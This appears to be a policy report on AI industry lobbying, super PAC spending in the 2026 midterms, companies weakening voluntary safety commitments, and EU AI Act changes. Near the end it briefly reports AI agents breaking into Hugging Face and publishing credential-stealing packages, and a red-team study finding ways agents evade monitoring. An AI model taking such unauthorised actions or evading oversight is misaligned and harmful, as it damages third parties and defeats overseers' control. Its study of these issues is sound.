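In the first half of 2026, 11 technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million, 10% more than a year earlier, according to Issue One. Spending by the AI laboratories grew much faster. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in those six months, more than in all of 2025.

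Meta's spending hardly changed from 2025. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Its total for the first nine months was about $19 million, close to three quarters of what it spent in all of 2025.

The Project On Government Oversight found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. It also reports a 23% rise from the second quarter, which would put that quarter's total at about $6.1 million. Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million, so the two groups must count differently, and the third-quarter figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

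None of these sums shows how much was spent opposing mandates. Anthropic outspent OpenAI, but it lobbied on subjects including AI safety standards, which it broadly supports. Issue One says Meta tried to get legal immunity added to a children's online safety bill, so part of Meta's budget went to a different issue. Lobbying can also be cheap. NetChoice, which testified against the Illinois audit bill, reported only $60,000 in federal lobbying from April to June.

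### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of super PACs account for most of the election money related to AI regulation.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and follow Sacks's approach to regulation. It wants light rules and a single national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its separate policy advertising group, Build American AI, promotes federal rather than state regulation, according to *AI industry-backed group to spend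 millions pushing regulation agenda* (Axios, 2025).

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, followed a few months later and pledged $50 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. The condition probably matters less than it appears to, because a gift that covers a group's other costs lets it spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

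Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to the industry's super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The centre argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters, whichever side receives them. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so companies with that much at stake could afford to spend far more than $180 million, which is about one ten-thousandth of the two companies' combined value.

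Both networks copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily in 2024 to punish critics and reward allies in both parties. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found that Leading the Future also shares personnel with the crypto campaign.

The sources of money also overlap. By July 2026, AI donors had given more than $207 million to federal candidates, parties and committees, according to Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*. That included $42 million for Donald Trump and $23.8 million for Fairshake, neither of whom focuses specifically on AI rules. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, spent an estimated $474 million to keep Congress Republican, according to The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026). Adding Musk's money to the AI total would greatly exaggerate how large an issue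 AI regulation was in the campaign.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The largest political fight over AI in 2026 was a Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat so safe for Democrats that the primary effectively decides who wins it. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, one of several candidates, who co-wrote the RAISE Act.

Sledge counts $21.3 million spent by the two networks for and against Bores, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Other groups also spent money on the race. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that three AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores, so supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. Bores finished a close second in June.

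The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's money therefore didn't put an opponent of AI rules in the seat, and it served the donors mainly as a warning to other legislators. The result is equally awkward for the safety side, which had more money and a candidate who knew the subject well but still lost the race.

It's hard to say whether the spending changed the result. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for safety laws, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, which would suggest that the attacks helped him by making him famous. But his rise also coincided with millions of dollars in friendly advertising. During the campaign each network produced a poll that favoured its own side, and Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* called the advertisements' effect very unclear.

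Bores told Pluribus News, in an article that Arizona Capitol Times carried, that the result showed AI had gone from a minor issue to the forefront of politics. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) partly supports his view, saying that industry-backed groups had made the technology more visible to voters. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure.

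### What happened in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to figures Stan cites from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by writer Molly White. Crypto super PACs spent another $170 million. News reports often combined the two into $250 million, which makes the results hard to interpret.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the crypto and AI industries backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with a declared winner, spending $74.7 million on those losses. Crypto groups spent $64 million of that on the Ohio Senate race, so only about $11 million went to the other races, and some of that was also crypto money.

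A donor can report a high win rate without changing any results by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates those races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

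AI groups largely stayed out of the close races in November. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. The table lists the AI spending White reports in competitive seats, including spending in their primaries, and excludes crypto money.

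| Race | AI money | Candidate it favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million, Leading the Future | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million, Alliance for a Better Future | Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000, Alliance for a Better Future | Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000, Alliance for a Better Future | Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
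| Kansas Senate | $81,000, including Alliance for a Better Future | Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000, Public First, in the primary | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000, Leading the Future, in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $612,000, Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000, Public First, in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
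| Colorado 8th District | $1.6 million, Public First and You Can Push Back | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation. You Can Push Back is funded by a crypto billionaire but focuses mainly on AI regulation. Stan gives $4.8 million for South Carolina, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

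Party affiliation explains these results better than AI policy does. Seven of the eight Republicans whom AI groups supported lost, including one backed by Public First, and both Democrats won. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, describes a very strong election for Democrats, who did about four points better than public information had suggested. That year, a Republican who lost with $4 million of AI money would quite possibly have lost without it. For the same reason, Rutinel's victory in Colorado is weak evidence that voters reward candidates who favour AI safety rules.

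Voters did reject data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, according to Stan. But those votes were about electricity, water and noise, so they are a poor guide to how the same people would vote on mandatory testing.

### How losing campaigns can still buy influence

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Sam Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million left. Its supporters can answer that Bores will not be in Congress and that many candidates they backed will be.

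Money spent in safe seats may have had more influence than the November results suggest, because a donor who helps settle the primary there has in effect helped choose the representative. Fox News described Leading the Future's plan to spend $1.5 million on three Republicans with primary opponents in reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. But even reliable districts can be close in November. White listed the Montana seat as too close to call the morning after the election.

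The strategy also depends on frightening legislators whom the donors never spend money against. If the $8 million spent against Bores persuaded 100 other legislators to drop an AI bill, the donors spent $80,000 per legislator, far less than it would cost to defeat each of them. That effect would not appear in election results.

Crypto's experience suggests that such fear can be real but may not last. After Senator Sherrod Brown lost in Ohio in 2024, the head of the crypto company Coinbase said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The following year, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of digital dollar. In 2026 Brown won despite the $64 million, and White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid.

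There is little sign so far that the attack on Bores frightened other supporters of AI rules into silence. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it the month after Bores lost, and stricter proposals followed in the autumn. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat in Michigan, published an AI plan that The New Republic judged stricter than Bernie Sanders's in *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*. El-Sayed said he wasn't afraid of retaliation, and he won his Senate race. But legislators who were frightened would have kept quiet, so the visible cases are bound to make deterrence look weaker than it is.

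Votes in the new Congress will be better evidence of how the super PACs' spending affects lawmakers than the election was. Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune that the spending would "certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote". One test would be to compare how members who received help from Leading the Future voted on a preemption or audit measure with how similar members of the same party who received no help voted on it. Even then, a difference might only mean that the network had picked candidates who already agreed with it.

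## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

When legislators don't pass a mandate, the public has to rely on AI companies' promises. The companies have made many since 2023, and outside researchers have checked a good number of them. On the whole, the companies have done best on promises that were easy to keep, and several have weakened the most demanding one, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous.

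### The case for voluntary standards

Voluntary standards can be adopted faster than laws. The White House got its first AI safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023, more than two years before California enacted SB 53. Voluntary standards are also easier to revise than statutes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

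The companies also know the most about their own models. Liu points out that companies that help write the rules have less reason to fight them. Even Rost (2026), a harsh critic of self-governance, grants in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the leading laboratories have invested more in safety than any law required.

Voluntary commitments can cover companies in different countries more easily than laws can. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments come from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, and no single legislature governs them all.

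The best argument for voluntary commitments may be that they show legislators what is feasible. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article by the economist Thomas Lyon in *Regulation*, gives the example of DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1988 DuPont volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Two years later, governments tightened the ozone treaty to phase them out by 2000. DuPont profited from the stricter rule because it led the market in substitutes, but its promise was also more convincing evidence of what a ban would cost than lobbyists' testimony. AI companies have done something similar by publishing safety frameworks before any law required them.

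All of this assumes that companies do roughly what they promise.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

The most detailed check covers the White House commitments, which seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Each of the 16 companies received a one or zero on each indicator, based only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored everything separately, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

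The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
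| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because companies that don't make audio or images got full marks for labelling them. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

The study gives two figures for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir, a data analysis company, at zero in one place and 100% in another. The average across all commitments rounds to 53% either way. Some of the companies scored on weight security barely develop models and so had few weights to protect, but that does not explain why Meta also scored zero.

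A company that did the work but published nothing about it scored zero. This seriously limits the scores, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. The scores are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can verify than of what companies did. But some scores are generous. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

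The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Forum members may take safety more seriously, or they may just have more staff to write about it.

The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. To find out whether signing mattered, researchers would need to know what the companies did before they signed, or compare them with similar companies that never signed.

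The wording of the voluntary commitments made it easy for companies to claim compliance. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, and one commitment was to work on "protecting children", with no details on how.

### What happened to the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. They also promised to publish safety frameworks containing the thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, the details were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

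In February 2025 a watchdog called The Midas Project found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, had missed that deadline for at least part of the promise (its announcement appears in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). By the end of that year there were 20 signatories, and 12 had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

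*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories was among the 12 companies with frameworks. One of them, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none in the summer of 2026. That weakens the argument that pledges work across borders, though Mistral's failure shows that the problem wasn't confined to China.

The 12 published frameworks are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

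Nuclear power is a very demanding standard for a three-year-old practice, so the low scores don't by themselves mean that the companies were careless. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which is a more useful figure for comparison. At least one company had already committed to each of those practices on paper, so most of them are probably feasible. The gap was largest for internal governance, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor, and banks have done both for decades.

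No framework scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk was acceptable. Most used words like "severe" without defining them. Most companies said they "may consider" pausing development or would act "as appropriate", and left the final decision to their executives, which makes these commitments hard to break.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only the companies' documents, and a company with a poor document may have good practices. Asking companies about their practices doesn't settle the question either. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, recorded that xAI had substantially implemented its framework, based on xAI's survey response. Eight months later the institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

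That later judgment comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators.

| Company | Previous grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
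| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Four of the eight companies with an earlier grade received a lower one this time, and one received a higher one. Part of the decline may come from two new indicators, on military use and on how companies respond to harm. The index also isn't neutral, since it gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and one of the seven graders founded the campaign group Encode. Still, the ranking is close to the one in the White House study, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the top three in both.

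### Companies that weakened their own policies

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by weakening it. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In February, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" show such experts unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately into something it "may" do.

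Google DeepMind made similar changes. One of its thresholds had applied to models that substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and the dates. It also allowed the company to justify releasing a model by comparing the model's risk with that of competitors' models. If several companies do this, each can lower its standards because the others have.

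Neither company published a clear justification. Anthropic published one in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The explanation makes the change easier to judge, but Anthropic still gave up the most demanding part of its policy. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause.

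These changes have a reasonable defence. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, it loses customers and researchers while the world gets the dangerous model anyway. A company might well break a promise under pressure if keeping it would be ruinous, so a weaker promise could be more honest. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Neither offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause.

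But the signatories of the Seoul commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control, whatever their competitors did. A policy that makes stopping depend on rivals is hard to reconcile with that promise, which no one can enforce. Outside observers also saw Anthropic's earlier policy revision, in May 2025, as a weakening, and Rost notes that no outside body could object or demand a justification.

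### Why companies make promises and how much they offer

Before AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argued in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that companies regulate themselves to keep the public from seeking a law.

In a simple version of the model, a mandate would be worth 100 to the public, but passing it would cost 30 in campaigning and lobbying. If companies do nothing, the public gains a net 70 by campaigning for the law. If companies voluntarily provide safety worth 70, the law would add only 30, which is what it would cost to pass, so the public gains nothing by campaigning for it. The companies therefore offer 70 and no more.

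Suppose a law's benefits are worth 100. If passing it would cost 90, companies can prevent it by offering voluntary pledges worth 10. If passing it would cost more than 100, they don't need to offer anything. Companies therefore make weaker pledges when a mandate is less likely.

In this model, the public does no worse by accepting the companies' offer than by fighting for a law, since a law worth 100 with a political cost of 30 also leaves a net gain of 70. But when the political cost is 90, the public gets only a tenth of the safety a law would bring. Companies therefore benefit from making laws harder to pass. If they raised the political cost from 30 to 90, for instance by funding super PACs, they could offer 60 less.

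Some evidence for the theory comes from the chemical industry. Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups to measure how likely regulation was, and found that a greater threat of regulation led companies to release smaller amounts of toxic material.

The model assumes the public knows how much safety companies deliver. Suppose companies promise safety worth 70 but deliver only 35. A mandate would then add 65 at a cost of 30. The public would campaign for the mandate if it knew about the shortfall, but not if it believed the promise. Checking whether companies keep their pledges therefore matters even to people who think voluntary standards are sufficient.

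Lyon's article in Regulation distinguishes industry pledges, which companies make when they fear a law, from voluntary government programmes, which governments tend to create when they can't pass one. In 1993, for example, President Clinton proposed taxing energy to slow climate change, gave up after fierce resistance, and offered subsidies and voluntary schemes instead. Lyon warns that such programmes can make laws harder to pass, because an industry that expects a pleasant alternative has more reason to fight the mandate. The June 2026 executive order on voluntary model reviews looks more like one of these programmes than like a pledge from an industry that fears a law.

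### Whether the AI record fits the model

The timing partly fits the model. Companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 agreed to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so they evidently thought regulation was possible. The threat of federal regulation receded when President Trump took office in January 2025, and xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks that year.

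Which commitments the companies weakened is better evidence than when they weakened them. They weakened their commitments to pause the most, and by early 2026 no state was close to forcing a developer to hold back a dangerous model. Newsom had vetoed such a rule in California, and Hochul had agreed to amend New York's. Legislators were more serious about published frameworks and audits, and the companies did more in those areas. The Future of Life Institute found that five of them published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, and that Anthropic's included commitments to third-party audits. Some of this was preparation to comply with the law, and the model isn't about legal compliance.

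Other facts fit the model less well. The threat from the states grew during 2025, yet companies began rewriting their commitments that year. SB 53 may even have encouraged this, because a law that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in August 2025, a month before the bill's final votes. The model can't explain this effect, because in it a more likely mandate always produces a stronger pledge.

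The model treats an industry as a single actor, too. AI companies compete, and competition alone could explain why they dropped their pledges to pause, even if the threat of regulation had stayed the same. The model also doesn't explain why Anthropic supported SB 53, though a motive like DuPont's might.

There are too few companies, and too many things changed at once, to tell these explanations apart. I think companies retreated from their commitments to pause mostly because of competition, and that facing no legal threat made it easy.

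### When a weak law makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a weak law isn't always better than none, even if pledges are unreliable.

In one economic model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist, such as a medical software company, then adapts the system and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue in proportions they agree on beforehand. Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.

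In their main example, if revenue is split evenly and there is no regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it further to 0.5. Each makes a profit of about 0.19.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below what the companies were already achieving. The developer realises the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless, so it spends nothing on safety. The specialist does all the safety work and stops at the minimum, which leaves the product slightly less safe than before. The developer's profit rises to about 0.25, and the specialist's falls almost to zero.

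Laufer and colleagues prove that in the basic version of the model, some weak rule of this kind backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as both get some. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire. In a simulation with three specialists, a rule for specialists alone made the products less safe in two of the three fields.

Regulating both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and, with an even split, each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked to make that deal voluntarily, but neither could trust the other to do its share. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

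The result is relevant to the White House's March 2026 proposal to let states police harmful uses of AI but not its development. Under the model, developers might leave safety to their customers if the states' laws on harmful uses required little. The result is less relevant to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and isn't an argument against them, because they apply to the developer.

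The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, however. The basic model reduces safety to a single number, assumes that customers reward it, and lets the specialist make up for anything the developer neglects. A hospital software company can check medical advice, but it can't do much about an AI model that helps other users build a biological weapon. The economic model also assumes strict penalties for companies that fall short, which few AI laws impose. It gives legislators good reason to check whom a weak rule applies to, but they can't use it to estimate how much safety would rise or fall.

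### What companies offered in late 2026

On November 9, 2026, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with six countries, including France and Canada. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents.

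The Paris Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments in some ways. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, whereas Seoul had a deadline and required each company to set its own thresholds. Google and Meta signed the Seoul commitments but not the Paris Call, and neither the United States nor China joined it. The promise to share incident alerts may be useful, since a company can warn others about a new kind of failure without losing much. But researchers will struggle to tell whether a company has broken a promise to allow testing "where appropriate".

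The access companies gave outside assessors is more substantial. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

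Researchers with such access can find things that aren't in the public documents Wang and colleagues relied on. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

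These arrangements partly meet the call by Brundage and colleagues for deeper audits of the most advanced developers. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write those recommendations, so they were partly describing their own future work. Brundage and colleagues also recommend disclosing financial ties and requiring waiting periods when people move between auditors and AI companies.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. But bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't ask them to leave. An AI company could end its agreement after an embarrassing report. Rost identifies the same weakness in the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models only when developers let it. An assessor who wants to keep access may also soften a report, even if the company never asks for changes.

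The timing of OpenAI's agreements and the Paris Call fits the model of self-regulation, because they came after Democrats won control of Congress, when a federal mandate had become more likely. Anthropic's arrangement with METR fits the model less well, because Anthropic announced it before the election, two weeks after the Senate's AI talks stalled. OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to invite scrutiny, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

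### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16 California sued OpenAI over that break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state is trying to hold OpenAI responsible under general law, which applies to AI companies even where legislators have set no standard for how safe a model must be.

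Lawsuits can make up for some weaknesses of voluntary commitments. A company can decline to answer a researcher's survey, but a court can order it to hand over internal documents and make its employees testify. If those documents showed that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, its public promises would do little to protect it in court. Other developers would also learn some of what courts expect of them, without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

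The disadvantage is that the state sued only after an attack. That may be acceptable for a break-in at a software company, but a lawsuit would be no help after a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Litigation is also slow, and the court may decide the case on narrow grounds that have little bearing on other models.

The suit could lead developers that fear being sued to test their models more carefully and invite in more assessors. It could also lead their lawyers to advise them to promise as little as possible, because if a company breaks a specific public commitment, plaintiffs can use it as evidence.

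## How binding rules fared in other countries and other industries

American resistance to AI mandates might come from something peculiar to the United States, such as the Senate's 60-vote rule, or to AI, such as how quickly it changes. If the cause were American politics, AI mandates should pass more easily abroad. The record there is mixed, since the EU and South Korea have binding AI laws but Canada's bill died. Congress should have less trouble regulating other industries if the cause were AI, but that record is also mixed. Congress made reliability standards mandatory for electricity, but it rejected even voluntary standards for cybersecurity and has barred most rules on the safety of space passengers since 2004.

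### How Europe came to regulate general-purpose models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It borrowed its approach from product safety law, so the rules depended on what a system was for, and many of them covered "high-risk" uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament and the national governments each added rules for them, even though no accident had happened.

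In November 2023, shortly before what was meant to be the final negotiating session, Germany, France and Italy rejected binding rules for AI models such as GPT-4. They wanted developers to regulate themselves, with stricter rules only for high-risk applications, according to Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. The law would then have covered the ChatGPT app but not the model behind it. Euractiv (2023) reported that the three governments wanted no penalties until companies had systematically broken their codes of conduct and officials had analysed the failures. The codes would have required companies to publish data sheets on each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service.

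These governments had companies to protect. Germany championed the developer Aleph Alpha, which SAP and Bosch had funded. In France, former digital minister Cédric O led the lobbying for the developer Mistral. Europe's creative industries lobbied on the other side because they wanted developers to disclose their training data. A parliamentary official told Euractiv that the three governments' plan was "a declaration of war".

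Germany, France and Italy couldn't block the law by themselves. Under EU voting rules, a blocking minority needs at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. The three had about 47% of the population but were one country short. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and all 27 governments endorsed it two months later.

Under the deal, the law requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A code of practice explains how to carry out these duties. The idea for the code apparently came from the three governments' plan, since neither the Parliament nor the member governments as a group had proposed one earlier.

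The code could also serve as a stopgap until technical standards were written. European standards bodies usually write the technical details for product safety laws, but that takes years, and no standard for frontier models existed.

### What companies gain by signing the code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from Malta's data protection office (IDPC). They finished in July 2025, two months late.

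A company can refuse to sign the code, but it is still bound by the duties in the law and must show that it meets them some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and it may count compliance in their favour when setting fines. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

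Companies also had a reason to help write the code. If the experts had failed to produce an adequate one, the Commission could have imposed its own rules. American developers faced no comparable threat when they wrote their safety frameworks.

The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Aleph Alpha and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which publicly refused to sign, isn't on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

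The voluntary code defines a "serious incident" more broadly than the law does. Legislators wrote the law's definition with AI products in mind, before they added the rules on models. It covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so the law's wording might not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The code and the Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding.

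OpenAI, a signatory, reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. But it didn't report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks the unclear definition may be part of the reason. If so, the EU's reporting duty is binding but leaves companies a lot of room to decide what it covers.

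### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and cut

The EU began to loosen the AI Act before most of it applied. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved them in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. They took effect on July 27, six days before the main rules on high-risk systems were due to start.

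| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| National schemes for testing AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
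| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

According to Cooley, the delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready, so companies couldn't tell how to prove that they complied. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces a press release from the national governments, also attributes the delay to EU leaders' call for a "simplification revolution" after two reports warned that Europe was becoming less competitive.

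The Omnibus also cut some duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI. Machinery makers won't have to follow most of the high-risk rules directly, although the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements under a separate machinery law. Parliament and the governments rejected a proposal to drop the requirement that companies register systems they have judged exempt from the high-risk rules.

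Ojanen and colleagues had called this proposal a test of Europe's political commitment. The duties on general-purpose models, which nearly stopped the law from passing in 2023, came through intact, but the high-risk rules, which had been in the plan since 2021, did not. One likely explanation is that the frontier duties fall on a few companies, most of them American, and their code of practice was ready, while the high-risk rules affect far more European businesses and their standards weren't finished. Colorado's repeal and Illinois's audit law followed a similar pattern in 2026, so it may not be limited to Europe.

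### Where European enforcement stands

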